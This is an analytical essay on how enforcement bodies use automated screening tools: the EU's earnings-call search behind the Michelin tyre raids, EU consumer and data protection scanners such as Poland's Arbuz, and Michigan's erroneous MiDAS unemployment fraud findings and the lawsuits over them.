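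A financial data provider supplied the European Commission with transcripts of several hundred thousand earnings calls from many sectors and regions. The Commission compiled two lists of two-word search terms. Nearly 100 terms concerned strategic business decisions, such as "price discipline", and more than 400 concerned how competitors were behaving or would behave, such as "industry following". Squire Patton Boggs' *Court Judgment Reveals the Extent of European Commission Market Surveillance* gives the fullest account of the search.

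About half of the calls contained at least one of the terms, which would be about 150,000 calls in a database of 300,000, so a hit by itself meant almost nothing. The useful signal was how often the terms came up across a whole sector, and the tyre sector stood out.

Officials then read the main tyre makers' calls, including those the search had not flagged, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. They picked out statements containing phrases such as "we want to send a signal" and "we are able to". Some of these phrases are ordinary business talk, but the pattern across calls was stronger evidence. The Commission noted that managers often spoke of price rises when raw material and energy costs were rising, and spoke against price cuts when those costs were falling, according to *Fear of talking?* (2025), an article by Cartel Damage Claims, a firm that pursues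 claims against cartels. The talk of price rises is weak evidence, because any company facing higher costs would want to charge more, but competition should push prices down when costs fall, so speaking against cuts then is more telling.

### The raids

The Commission ordered the inspection of Michelin on 10 January 2024 and began its searches on 30 January. Reuters' *Pirelli, Continental, Michelin and others targeted in EU raids* (2024) reports that Pirelli and Continental were among the other targets and that shares in the companies fell. In a press release reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission carries out unannounced antitrust inspections in the tyres sector*, the Commission said it was investigating new replacement tyres for cars, vans, trucks and buses, and stressed that an inspection does not mean a company is guilty.

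The inspection at Michelin continued until March. Officials visited offices, took laptops, phones, tablets and storage devices, copied their contents and questioned several people, according to a case summary in a bulletin from the Court of Justice of the European Union. In June 2024 the Commission also inspected a consultancy firm in two EU countries, suspecting that it had helped or prompted the tyre makers to coordinate (European Commission, *Commission carries out further unannounced antitrust inspections in tyres sector cartel investigation*, 2024).

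### The test for an inspection

Article 20(4) of Regulation 1/2003, the main EU law on antitrust procedure, lets the Commission order a company to submit to an inspection without first getting a judge's warrant. The company can challenge the order afterwards, and the General Court reviews it in full because an inspection intrudes on private premises, which EU law protects for companies as well as for people. In the United States, by contrast, courts mostly do not review officials' choice of whom to pursue.

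The order must state its reasons, and the Commission must already have "sufficiently serious indicia" of a breach, meaning signs strong enough to justify suspicion.

The statement of reasons has to give the subject and purpose of the inspection, so that the company knows how far it must cooperate and can defend itself. Officials may search only for documents within that subject. But the Commission need not define the market precisely, give the exact legal classification of the conduct or say when it took place, because it usually lacks those details so early in an investigation. It need not reveal its indicia either. In Michelin's order, the Commission wrote only that it had "information" and "evidence" of coordination, without giving their nature, form, date or author, and the court accepted this. Fuller disclosure would help the company's defence but could weaken the investigation.

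The Commission's interpretation of the indicia has to be plausible, even if other interpretations are possible, but the indicia do not have to prove a breach. Judges weigh them together because they may reinforce one another. The court examines the indicia if the company gives some reason to doubt them.

A search on this scale can easily turn up plausible signals by chance. Suppose that one innocent call in 100 contains a sentence that a suspicious reader could take for a signal. Six companies that each hold four calls a year for five years hold 120 calls. If the calls are independent, the chance that at least one contains such a sentence is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Across 300,000 calls, about 3,000 would contain one. A single suspicious sentence from so wide a search is therefore weak evidence, while a cluster in one industry is much stronger. Judges can take this into account only if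 they know how many calls officials searched, which they did in this case.

### Michelin's challenge

Michelin asked the court to annul both the inspection order and the steps officials took during the inspection (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 8 April 2024*, 2024). The court held that misconduct during an inspection cannot make the order for it unlawful. It considered Michelin's complaints about the search only as possible evidence of flaws in the order.

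Michelin first argued that the order's wording left the scope of the suspicion unclear. The Commission had referred to agreements "and/or" concerted practices, and to coordination on prices, "in particular" wholesale prices. It had also mentioned exchanges of information, "including" through public channels, over periods of "at least" a certain length. The court found that the examples made the suspicion easier to understand, and that the choice between "agreement" and "concerted practice" could be made later.

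Michelin then argued that the Commission did not have serious indicia, mainly because its managers' statements had innocent explanations.

| Michelin's argument | Answer from the Commission or the court |
|---|---|
| Such statements are common in the tyre industry and elsewhere | Even so, the Commission may check its suspicions (court) |
| Managers made them while answering analysts' questions | The Commission's interpretation is still plausible (court) |
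| French law requires earnings calls, to keep markets transparent | Companies may hold the calls but may not use them to collude (Commission) |
| The statements reflected inflation and a premium pricing policy | Managers also discussed wholesale prices, and guidance from headquarters probably influenced prices along the supply chain (Commission) |

The court left the question of what the statements meant to a later stage of the case, when the Commission would have to prove a breach. Michelin could therefore have lost even if its explanation was better, as long as the Commission's was plausible.

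Michelin also called the inspection disproportionate. The court replied that the Commission could not rule out that someone would hide or destroy evidence, and that Michelin had not shown that a milder measure would have worked.

### Why the court annulled the earlier period

The order also covered a period before the main one, for which the Commission relied on remarks in later calls about earlier events. The court found this insufficient. Slaughter and May explain that the Commission's search had also covered those years and had found no relevant statement from the time.

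The cut-off was 16 January 2019 (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin welcomes EU court ruling in antitrust case*, 2025). The court held that the order was arbitrary for the period before that date and breached Michelin's right to respect for its premises and communications. The Commission cannot use any evidence it seized that relates to those years (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*, 2025). Michelin said in a statement on 17 July that it did not intend to appeal, according to European Rubber Journal. The Commission said it would study the ruling (Rubber Journal Asia, *Michelin wins partial win against EU over raids*).

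The fragrance maker Symrise had less success in court than Michelin. The General Court upheld in full the order to inspect it. Clifford Chance's *The EU General Court Clarifies Scope of European Commission Dawn Raid Powers* (2025) compares the two cases.

The search results counted against the Commission because it had already searched the earlier years and could hardly argue that evidence from them might still turn up in the transcripts. A search that finds nothing is poor evidence that nothing happened, unless officials know how often it misses real signals. But the court did not have to decide whether the tyre makers had coordinated before 2019. The Commission needed indicia for that period, and it had none that the court would accept.

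### Was the tool AI?

Law firms differ on whether to describe the Commission's screening as AI. Noerr's *AI-assisted analysis of companies’ public communications triggers EU Commission’s antitrust Dawn Raids* (2025) argues that the court implicitly validated the use of AI to screen public information, and Oppenhoff's *Signalling 2.0* (2025) also describes the evaluation as partly AI-aided. Squire Patton Boggs and Slaughter and May explain the method in more detail but don't call it AI.

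Slaughter and May note that the judgment was at first available only in French. According to Cartel Damage Claims, it covers the method in paragraphs 91 to 104. All three accounts of those paragraphs report that the Commission built a database, counted word pairs from lists it had drawn up, and had staff read the calls. The method as described would run on an ordinary search program and does not require a model that learns from data, though the Commission may have used more advanced software at some point.

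The tool was therefore transparent to the officials who used it, because they had its list of terms and could see exactly why a company's calls stood out. Anyone with the same transcripts could repeat the count. Noerr's conclusion goes too far if it covers tools whose scores nobody can explain, because the court did not consider such a tool.

The inputs were harder to check. An outside provider supplied the transcripts, and a mistranscribed word could create a hit or hide one. An official reading the transcript might not notice the error, but Michelin could have, because its managers were on the calls. In the reported arguments, Michelin disputed the meaning of the statements but not the accuracy of the transcripts.

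### What the court and Michelin learned

The order did not state how the Commission had identified Michelin. The Commission explained its indicia in its written defence, after Michelin had sued, and the screening first became public in the judgment. A company that submits to an inspection without suing may never learn that a search of its earnings calls prompted the inspection.

According to Cartel Damage Claims, the court found the combination of counting and reading reasonable. Neither that account nor those of Squire Patton Boggs and Slaughter and May mention any test of the tool's accuracy, such as how often a flagged industry turns out to contain a cartel. The bulletin's summary of the judgment omits the screening and covers only whether the indicia were serious enough.

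That omission makes sense if the tool supplied only a lead, meaning that officials used it to decide where to look and then found grounds for acting that don't depend on it. Its output is evidence if an enforcement body relies on it as a reason for acting. One way to tell the difference is to check whether the decision would still be justified without the output.

In Michelin's case, the Commission relied largely on what senior managers had said on the calls, as Ashurst's *General Court* notes. A judge could read those statements and Michelin could respond to them, however the Commission had found them. In a signalling case, the statements may themselves be part of the breach. If the word search had been unreliable, the main harm would have been the time officials spent reading harmless calls.

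One of the Commission's arguments was that the tyre makers' statements departed from normal behaviour in other sectors, which nobody can judge without looking at those sectors. If the terms on the Commission's lists come up more in industries with volatile raw material costs, the tyre makers' statements could stand out for an innocent reason. The court did not have to resolve this, because it held that the Commission could check its suspicions even if such statements were common.

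### When the pattern is all there is

Tools that search for patterns in figures, such as the UK competition regulator's bid-rigging tool, come closer to supplying evidence. Signs of a cartel in tender data might include losing bids that are oddly close together or companies that take turns winning.

Suppose four companies compete for eight contracts and win in strict rotation. If each company were equally likely to win each contract, the chance of this would be 24 in 65,536, or about 1 in 2,700. A regulator that searched 10,000 groups of eight contracts would therefore expect to find about four such rotations by luck. Rotation can also have an innocent cause, for example if a company that has just won a contract is too busy to compete for the next.

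Unlike an earnings call, the bids contain no statements for a judge to read. Officials could treat the rotation as a lead and look for emails or a witness. If they asked to enter a company's offices based on the rotation alone, a court could not judge that evidence without knowing how many groups the tool had searched and how often it was wrong. The Michelin judgment does not settle how demanding a court should be in that situation, because the Commission had statements to show.

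### What the Commission cannot find out

The IRS audits random taxpayers to learn what its selection tools miss. The Commission cannot use random inspections to measure how common cartels are in industries that its tools do not flag, because it must already have serious indicia about a company before it can order an inspection. Noerr points out that this rule prevents fishing expeditions.

The Commission could still test the word lists at little expense by having officials read a random sample of earnings calls from sectors that the search did not flag. The calls are public, so this would not burden any company. If officials read 300 and found nothing suspicious, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such calls contained a suspicious statement. The Commission did read the tyre makers' unflagged calls, which could have revealed wording missing from its lists, but only in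 an industry that the search had already flagged.

No such sample would reveal a cartel whose members keep quiet in public, and companies can learn to avoid words that raise suspicion. Squire Patton Boggs advises businesses to replace language that could imply alignment with competitors with "antitrust-sensitive phrasing". A manager who follows this advice may stop signalling or may signal in different words, and a fixed list of terms cannot distinguish between the two. The SEC similarly worried that investment advisers might learn to write in ways that evade its fraud model.

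### The tyre case in 2026

When the court ruled, the Commission had not established that the tyre makers had broken competition law, and it is unclear how far its investigation has progressed since. Its inspection powers may change. The day after the judgment, the Commission opened a consultation on its antitrust procedures, including whether officials should be able to inspect and seize documents remotely. It planned to publish an impact assessment by September 2026, according to Slaughter and May.

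In a separate case in June 2026, the Turkish Competition Authority fined Michelin and other tyre suppliers and distributors a total of €72.9 million and found that Michelin had taken part in concerted practices on price movements, according to Mondaq's *TCA Imposes The First Sector-Wide Fines In The Tyre Market*. That investigation began with complaints, and during on-site inspections officials collected WhatsApp messages and emails about rivals' price increases. The Turkish case therefore gives little indication of whether the Commission can prove coordination from what managers said in public.

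## Scanning websites for consumer and data protection violations

Consumer and data protection authorities have an advantage over the competition officials who searched earnings calls, because much of what they look for is on public web pages and in standard contracts. An online shop may run a countdown timer that restarts whenever a customer reloads the page, or show a cookie banner with a button to accept tracking but none to refuse it. Researchers use the terms "dark patterns" and "deceptive design patterns" for interfaces like these, which mislead users or push them into choices that benefit the business. Unfair contract terms can do similar harm.

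There are far more websites than officials to check them. In *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the EU between January and April 2025 about how they use tools to cope with the number of sites. Three worked for consumer protection agencies, three for data protection agencies, and the others for a business, a campaign group and a policy-making organisation.

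### From a web page to a case file

Rossi and Parkin divide the work into seven steps, although not every authority carries out all of them. An authority may start by publishing guidance, so that businesses can comply before anyone investigates them. Next, officials collect pages by hand or with a scraper, a program that can visit thousands of websites and save their content. They screen this material for possible violations and choose which to pursue, partly on the basis of complaints, press attention and company size. They then gather facts that no web page contains, decide whether the business broke the law, and act. Some authorities later check whether the business has brought back the old design.

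Suppose a scan finds an online shop that displays a countdown timer and the message "only two left in stock". Software can test the timer by reloading the page repeatedly and recording whether the countdown restarts. To find out whether the stock message is true, officials have to ask the business for its records or inspect its premises. They may also need a certified document from the website registry to establish who owns the shop, because owners often hide their details. Tools therefore help much more with collecting and screening than with the later stages of an investigation.

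### The Polish contract tool

Poland's Office of Competition and Consumer Protection (UOKiK) uses an AI tool called Arbuz to find unfair terms in the standard contracts that businesses offer consumers. *CLAUDETTE* (2018), a paper on a similar detector, explains that a term is unfair under EU law if the consumer did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment.

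UOKiK launched a competition in 2021 to find a developer, and the National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB), a Polish research institute, won it. The project ran through 2022 and cost 1.45 million złoty, according to OPI PIB's *Artificial Intelligence detects illegal clauses in agreements*. UOKiK has used the tool since early 2023.

Arbuz uses a crawler to search the web for contracts, then analyses their text with search methods and transformer models, the type of model behind chatbots, as OPI PIB explains. A common way to combine the two is to convert each clause into a list of numbers, so that clauses with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then find the closest matches among clauses known to be unlawful. Case handlers receive the flagged clauses and decide whether to proceed. UOKiK's *Abusive clauses* describes how, if they do, UOKiK's president can issue a decision against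 the business and impose a fine.

UOKiK knows more about this tool than many enforcement bodies know about theirs. It curates the legal database the tool uses to flag clauses and trains its staff in how the system works. Nobody can easily trace a transformer's calculations from a clause to a flag, but an official can read a flagged clause, compare it with earlier decisions and reject the flag within minutes. Checking a label was much harder for the SEC's enforcers because each one was based on dozens of pages.

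Missed clauses are a bigger problem because officials never see them. Arbuz learned partly from a register of clauses that a specialist court had declared unlawful. In April 2016, UOKiK's president took over these decisions from the court, so the register largely reflects older contracts, though the tool also uses other sources. Two UOKiK lawyers, Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran (2025), stress in *Deploying AI-based tools* that Arbuz needs continuous training and human supervision. UOKiK could find out what the tool overlooks by having staff read a random sample of unflagged contracts, much as the IRS audits random taxpayers.

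A court ruling may also weaken the check on flagged clauses. According to Chambers' *AI is reviewing your contract templates online right now*, the EU's Court of Justice has held that a clause equivalent in wording to one on the register is invalid for that reason alone. The briefing predicts that officials will therefore assess flagged clauses more mechanically, with less attention to the rest of the contract. But clauses with similar wording can have different effects depending on the other terms. For example, a clause that lets a gym raise its fees mid-contract may be fair only if a later sentence lets members leave for free.

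### Evidence that a business cannot challenge

An authority that fines a business has to expect an appeal. One data protection official told Rossi and Parkin that the work required a "chain of proof" and a "bulletproof process". This means saving screenshots or recordings with the date and time, and documenting each step between the web page and the decision. The choice of browser can also affect whether someone else can reproduce a scan of a site's cookies. Rossi and Parkin checked nine detection tools from academic papers against these needs and found that the tools usually did not timestamp the data they collected.

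The interviewees worried most about opaque tools such as language models. They did not know whether courts would accept the output, and rules of evidence differ between EU countries. Some reported errors, such as a tool that wrongly flagged information as missing. Others were more positive. At one consumer agency, a language model found more possible dark patterns on a set of websites than staff had. Staff sometimes disagreed with it, but many of its suggestions were useful.

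Rossi and Parkin conclude that opaque tools are fit only for inspiration or exploration. This seems right for tools that collect evidence, since a judge must be able to trust the recording. It may be too strict for a tool that only supplies a lead, as the word search did in the Michelin case. If a properly documented recording shows a shop's timer restarting, it is proof regardless of why the model picked that shop.

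Opacity still matters if the shop complains that the authority singled it out. In some countries, authorities must select cases transparently so that they do not appear to target a particular business. An official who cannot explain why a model flagged one shop and not its competitors will struggle to show that the selection was transparent.

### Design patterns and legal violations

Researchers usually build tools to find dark patterns, but officials need to find violations of the law. One consumer protection official told Rossi and Parkin that the term "dark pattern" meant nothing to them. Design researchers drew up most lists of these patterns, and the categories in those lists often differ from legal ones.

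Some violations match features that a scanning tool can detect. EU data protection law requires consent to be an "unambiguous indication" of what the user wants, and in 2019 the Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box does not count, so a program can look for pre-ticked boxes. But a shop might label its refusal button "No thanks, I'd rather pay full price" to make customers feel guilty. A tool can find that button, but whether it is unlawful depends on the context and on case law that may not exist yet.

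Only four of the nine academic tools were designed to find legal violations, and all four examine cookie banners. These banners are common, and software can check fairly easily whether one has a button to refuse cookies.

### The pull of violations that tools can find

An interviewee from a consumer protection agency worried that authorities might pursue some practices because "some tools may be easier to build than others". UOKiK's second AI project, a detector for dark patterns, shows how difficult some tools are to build. Since work began in 2023, staff have analysed more than 300 websites, extracted manipulative code from 100 of them and measured shoppers' eye movements and brain activity. They also tested a GPT chatbot, but had to correct its mistakes. The tool was still being tested in March 2026, according to UOKiK (2026).

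Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran point out that it is often impossible to tell from a website's source code whether a message such as "18 users have purchased this product" is true. Claims about scarcity pose the same problem, so a scan can find these messages but cannot determine which are false. In UOKiK's research, 51% of respondents said they had bought something under the influence of a message about limited availability.

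What a scanning tool can document affects how an authority spends its time. Suppose officials need two days to close a case about a missing refusal button, because a tool has already documented it, and 20 days to investigate whether a stock message is false. In 200 days they can close 100 button cases or ten stock cases. The button cases are the better choice unless a false stock message does more than ten times as much harm as a missing button. It might, since it can lead people to spend money they would otherwise keep. But an authority that measures success by cases closed has little reason to compare the harms, and its statistics will make missing buttons look like the main problem on the web.

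Businesses can widen this gap. Rossi and Parkin report that some may block visits from government internet addresses or write code that software struggles to read. Others could move the deception onto their own servers, where a scan of the page cannot detect it. Large companies can probably do this more easily than small shops, which may not know that a web service they bought contains a dark pattern. Enforcement would then shift towards small firms, as Engstrom and colleagues also expected if advisers learned to evade the SEC's model.

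### How far nine interviews go

Rossi and Parkin found their interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations, and spoke to each for an hour at most. Only one interviewee raised the worry about easy tools. They did not interview the academics who build tools, and they excluded commercial products, which no interviewee mentioned.

None of the nine practitioners believed that legal proceedings could rely on automated tools alone, but unanimous answers from so small a group prove little. If one in ten practitioners did believe this, a random group of nine would still include none of them 39% of the time. The study is better evidence of which obstacles exist than of how common they are. Its findings on the accuracy of language models may also become outdated sooner than its findings on evidence, because models change faster than court procedure.

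*The transformative potential of Enforcement Technology (EnfTech) in Consumer Law* (Riefa and Coll, 2024) collects 18 case studies of technology that consumer authorities already used. *AI and Consumer Protection* (Riefa, Gachuiri and Rivas) describes the results. The case studies cover eight agencies, which use the tools for tasks ranging from analysing complaints to calculating sanctions. Riefa estimates that about 40% of uses involved AI in 2022 and 66% in 2023.

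That rise is uncertain because 66% represents only 12 of 18 cases, and reclassifying two of them would lower the share to 56%. Riefa questions whether everything the agencies describe as AI is AI. She also warns that the sample consists of the most advanced agencies and relies on their own accounts, so it cannot show how widespread AI is. It is also weak evidence of how well the tools work.

Riefa and Coll nevertheless conclude that enforcement technology is "no longer optional", according to the Consumers' Federation of Australia's *Enforcement Technology and Consumer Protection*. They are more cautious about AI, which they think may be useful but is not always the best tool. The problems they list include opacity, data quality, legal challenge and "low-hanging fruit", which is probably the same worry Rossi and Parkin's interviewee had about tools that are easy to build.

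### The UNCTAD checklist

In 2025 a working group at UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, produced the *Checklist for consumer protection agencies deploying Artificial Intelligence*, a voluntary guide with 15 items. UOKiK drafted it with El Salvador's consumer protection agency. Four of its themes directly concern whether officials can trust a tool, but each leaves something out if an outside company supplies the tool and keeps its workings secret.

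| Theme | What the checklist asks of an agency | What an agency would also need from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Put its data in one place, remove duplicates, correct errors and audit regularly | A description of the data behind the model |
| Review | Assess performance every three months, using measures such as accuracy, speed and user satisfaction | Notice of any change to the model between reviews |
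| Documentation | Publish plain-language explanations of how the system works and its limits, and keep records for audits | Enough detail to write those explanations |
| Human review | Have a qualified legal officer approve AI recommendations on enforcement | The text or record that prompted each recommendation |

The checklist tells agencies to ask vendors only for their tools' environmental footprint. It does not mention access to training data, test results or a right to audit the model. This omission is surprising because Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran had listed ownership, copyright and the ability to modify a tool among the issues to consider, and UOKiK had to outsource Arbuz's development. An agency that buys a finished commercial product will probably have less influence over what the vendor discloses than UOKiK, which commissioned Arbuz from a research institute.

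The advice on accuracy also needs more detail. If 20 of 1,000 contracts contain an unfair term, a tool that never flags anything is correct for 98% of them. A quarterly review should therefore report the share of unfair terms that the tool caught, which requires staff to read some of the contracts it didn't flag.

### What wider coverage is worth

A tool like Arbuz helps authorities find unfair terms without waiting for consumers to complain, as they used to. But officials then have to check the websites it flags. If a scan of 30,000 websites flagged 3,000 and each took half an hour to check, the checks would take 1,500 hours, most of a working year for one person, before any investigation began. One of Rossi and Parkin's interviewees said that regulators "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years". Authorities therefore tend to run campaigns against particular practices or sectors,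 and several interviewees had little use for tools that look for everything at once.

Wide scans are most useful when the rule is clear and a letter may solve the problem. Some authorities write to businesses first and fine only those that do not comply, and software can draft the letters. Mistakes do less harm at this stage, but they still do some. If a fifth of the 3,000 flags were wrong and nobody checked them, 600 businesses would receive a letter about a lawful design, and a small shop might change its website or pay a lawyer because it did not feel able to dispute the letter.

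Better detection may not lead to more enforcement. The Chambers briefing reported no significant increase in Polish cases about unfair terms, although some may still have been in progress. El Salvador's agency focused on a later stage, drafting legal decisions. It had planned to use AI for this but lacked the resources, so it built a simpler tool with some elements of AI that fills in templates for clear-cut violations. Legal staff complete and check each draft. UNCTAD reports that cases which used to take six to eight months now take about two.

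## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), issue fraud decisions and start collecting money from the people accused. Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS found fraud by tens of thousands of people. The state later reviewed the fully automated findings that nobody had appealed and reversed 85% of them.

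MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency had supplied, and did not learn from data. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling in a lawsuit over the findings, a federal judge in the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Any official could have read the rules, so complexity cannot explain why the errors lasted 22 months.

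The case still belongs here because the people affected by a finding, and many who acted on it, could not see the evidence behind it. The agency did not tell claimants why it suspected them. Staff who collected the debts were not responsible for checking them. According to a dissenting opinion in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a later federal appeals ruling in the same lawsuit, judges at appeal hearings had no access to MiDAS and no paper copies of the records.

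### How a mismatch became a fraud finding

According to the dissenting judge, Alice Batchelder, a case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers had reported and found an overlap. The comparison went back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming benefits.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire to the person's last known postal address, or posted it to their online account and sent a generic email. The form did not mention fraud and had two questions. One was whether the person had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer "no". The other was why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with eight possible answers.

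| Response to the second question | What MiDAS recorded |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed the claim or reported for them | Fraud |
| They had not yet been paid, had reported net pay, had misunderstood the rules or thought their employer had reported their earnings | An overpayment made by mistake |
| "Other" | Nothing automatic |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

None of the answer choices let people say that they had met the conditions for the benefit. They had 10 days to reply online or 14 on paper, and most of the automated fraud findings resulted from a missing reply, according to a US Department of Labor investigation that Batchelder cites. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess, so the rules treated a failure to reply as proof of intent.

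But people often failed to respond for other reasons. The agency did not check whether addresses were current, and the post office returned thousands of letters as undeliverable. People who did receive a notice could call for more information, but state auditors found that staff left more than 90% of those calls unanswered.

A fraud finding barred the person from benefits and required them to repay what they had received, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount and interest of 1% a month. Stephen Geskey, a former director of the agency, testified that this was the highest penalty in the country. Most states charged 10 to 15%. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff in the federal lawsuit, faced a penalty of $28,380 on benefits of $7,095. If a person did not appeal within 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for payment and could then intercept their tax refunds. If that did not cover the debt,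 the agency took money from their wages.

### Spreading a quarter's pay over its weeks

Employers reported wages by the quarter, but the agency needed to know whether a person had worked in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. MiDAS assigned pay to each week by dividing the quarter's total equally among its 13 weeks, a practice called income averaging or income spreading.

Batchelder gives the example of a woman who receives benefits in January, finds a job and earns $1,300 in March. The table assumes she claimed $100 a week for four weeks and earned the $1,300 evenly over the last four weeks of the quarter.

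| Weeks of the quarter | Benefits per week | Actual pay per week | Pay per week after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| 5–9 | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| 10–13 | $0 | $325 | $100 |

The claimant reported her earnings honestly, but averaging them makes it look as if she left $100 undeclared in every week she claimed. If MiDAS flagged the overlap four years later and recorded fraud, Batchelder calculates that she would owe $3,232: $400 in benefits, a $1,600 penalty and $1,232 in interest.

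Anyone who claims benefits and then finds work in the same quarter can be wrongly flagged this way, even though the benefit is meant to help people until they find work. The fault is also hard to catch by cleaning the data. Agencies following the UNCTAD checklist would remove duplicates and correct errors, but the employer's total of $1,300 is accurate. The false information appears only when the software turns that total into 13 invented weekly figures.

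### How the errors came to light

Geskey had advised the agency against using the logic trees to find fraud, but it kept them. The project's leader testified that he and Geskey had looked into an alleged tendency to treat all overpayments as fraud and had not found one. People the agency had accused of fraud sued in April 2015, in *Zynda v. Arwood*, and the state's Auditor General published a critical report in June.

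The agency stopped making automated fraud findings that August. According to the trial judge's 2021 ruling, also called *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, said staff had told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, the Department of Labor warned her that federal rules did not allow an automated system to determine fraud. In November it formally found that the agency had broken federal law, although she had argued that the rules contained no such limit.

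The agency and the Department of Labor then began to review the agency's past findings, although later court rulings attribute the review to the Auditor General. In the first 22,427 cases, the agency cleared 20,965 people of fraud, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The 93% error rate among the first 22,427 findings reviewed overstates the rate for the whole period. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for all 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 fully automated findings. If these included all of the first 22,427, it reversed about 74% of the other automated findings.

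It also reversed 44% of the 22,589 findings that MiDAS had started and staff had then handled. Findings that staff had handled contained far fewer errors, though the cases may also have differed. But staff applied the same logic trees, so an examiner who found no reply on file had to reach the same conclusion as the software. It is also unclear how much staff were involved. An agency witness said that an examiner had decided the case of Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, but the log recorded automatic changes seconds apart, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

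A reversal did not necessarily mean that the person had been entitled to the money. The Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw the unemployment agency, said that most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud, though it had an interest in stressing this. An earlier progress report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gave a different explanation for cases that staff had handled, attributing 72% of the 6,872 reversals so far to averaged wages. The Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of these people may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency could not prove it.

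By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. The fund that received penalties and interest had grown from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators had just taken $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. Some of that growth may predate MiDAS. Even so, an official judging the system by the money it brought in would have thought it a success.

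### Which checks would have worked sooner

The agency could have found the averaging fault before launch by entering a made-up claimant like the woman in the table. Testers would have known she was honest, so a fraud finding would have exposed the problem. The test would have cost almost nothing and required no access to the code. It would not have shown how many real people the fault affected or how many letters went to old addresses.

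The agency could have measured the effect of averaging by comparing findings with employers' weekly payroll records. It later said that employers were often reluctant to provide weekly figures, which makes the comparison impractical for tens of thousands of cases but not for a small number. Staff could also have searched for notices that listed the same earnings every week. Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, received a notice stating that she had earned $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks. Some people do earn the same amount every week, but the search would have given staff a list of cases to check first.

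The overturn rate, the share of decisions that judges reverse on appeal, was the easiest figure to collect. State auditors found that judges had upheld fraud findings in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That should have prompted an immediate investigation, but it could not establish the overall error rate. Only 4,955 findings, about 7% of the total, were resolved through appeals. If judges reversed 92% of those, they identified about 4,560 errors among nearly 68,000 findings, which leaves the accuracy of the rest unknown. Appealed findings may also differ from the rest, because people who know they are innocent are probably more likely to appeal, and people who never received a notice could not appeal in time.

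A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose staff had picked 100 fully automated findings at random in the first few months and contacted the claimant and the employer in each case. If the true error rate was 85%, they would have found about 85 errors, give or take seven. At three hours per case, the work would have taken one person about two months. Staff would have needed new evidence because reapplying the logic trees would have reproduced the same mistakes.

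Even counting returned letters would have helped. An agency that treats silence as proof of fraud needs to know how often its letters arrive.

### Suing the state

The agency settled the *Zynda* lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection on the automated findings and to review them. Michigan also passed a law that bars officials from finding fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy.

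In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910 for benefits he had received over the previous winter. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway, in June 2015. It later accepted that he had been eligible and had not misled anyone, and it returned his money. He and others sued the agency for compensation, arguing that it had breached the state constitution's guarantee of due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to be heard before the state takes someone's property.

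The agency first argued that the plaintiffs had sued too late. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that the six-month deadline ran from when a person lost property, not from the date of the notice. Bauserman had sued in time, but one of the other two plaintiffs had missed the deadline.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights. They cannot sue if the constitution leaves enforcement of the right to another branch of government, or if another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Neither exception applied in this case. Two of the three dissenting judges argued that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third, Elizabeth Clement, would have kept the test that lower courts already used and refused damages under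 it.

The court let the case proceed without deciding whether the agency had violated anyone's rights. In October 2022, the state agreed to settle it for $20 million.

### Suing officials and vendors

Cahoo and the other federal plaintiffs sued individual officials and three contractors. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit allowed their due process claim to proceed and rejected two others. It also rejected an attempt to blame the software, remarking that "MiDAS did not create itself".

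Four years later the same court ruled, by two votes to one, that Moffett-Massey and Geskey were immune. US officials do not have to pay damages unless earlier cases had clearly established the right they violated. By then the trial judge had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and only four plaintiffs had claims against the officials. The agency had sent notices giving each of them 30 days to appeal, and each had lost money months or years later. The majority found no earlier case that clearly condemned such a process. It agreed that letting a program make findings about a person's intent "does not make sense".

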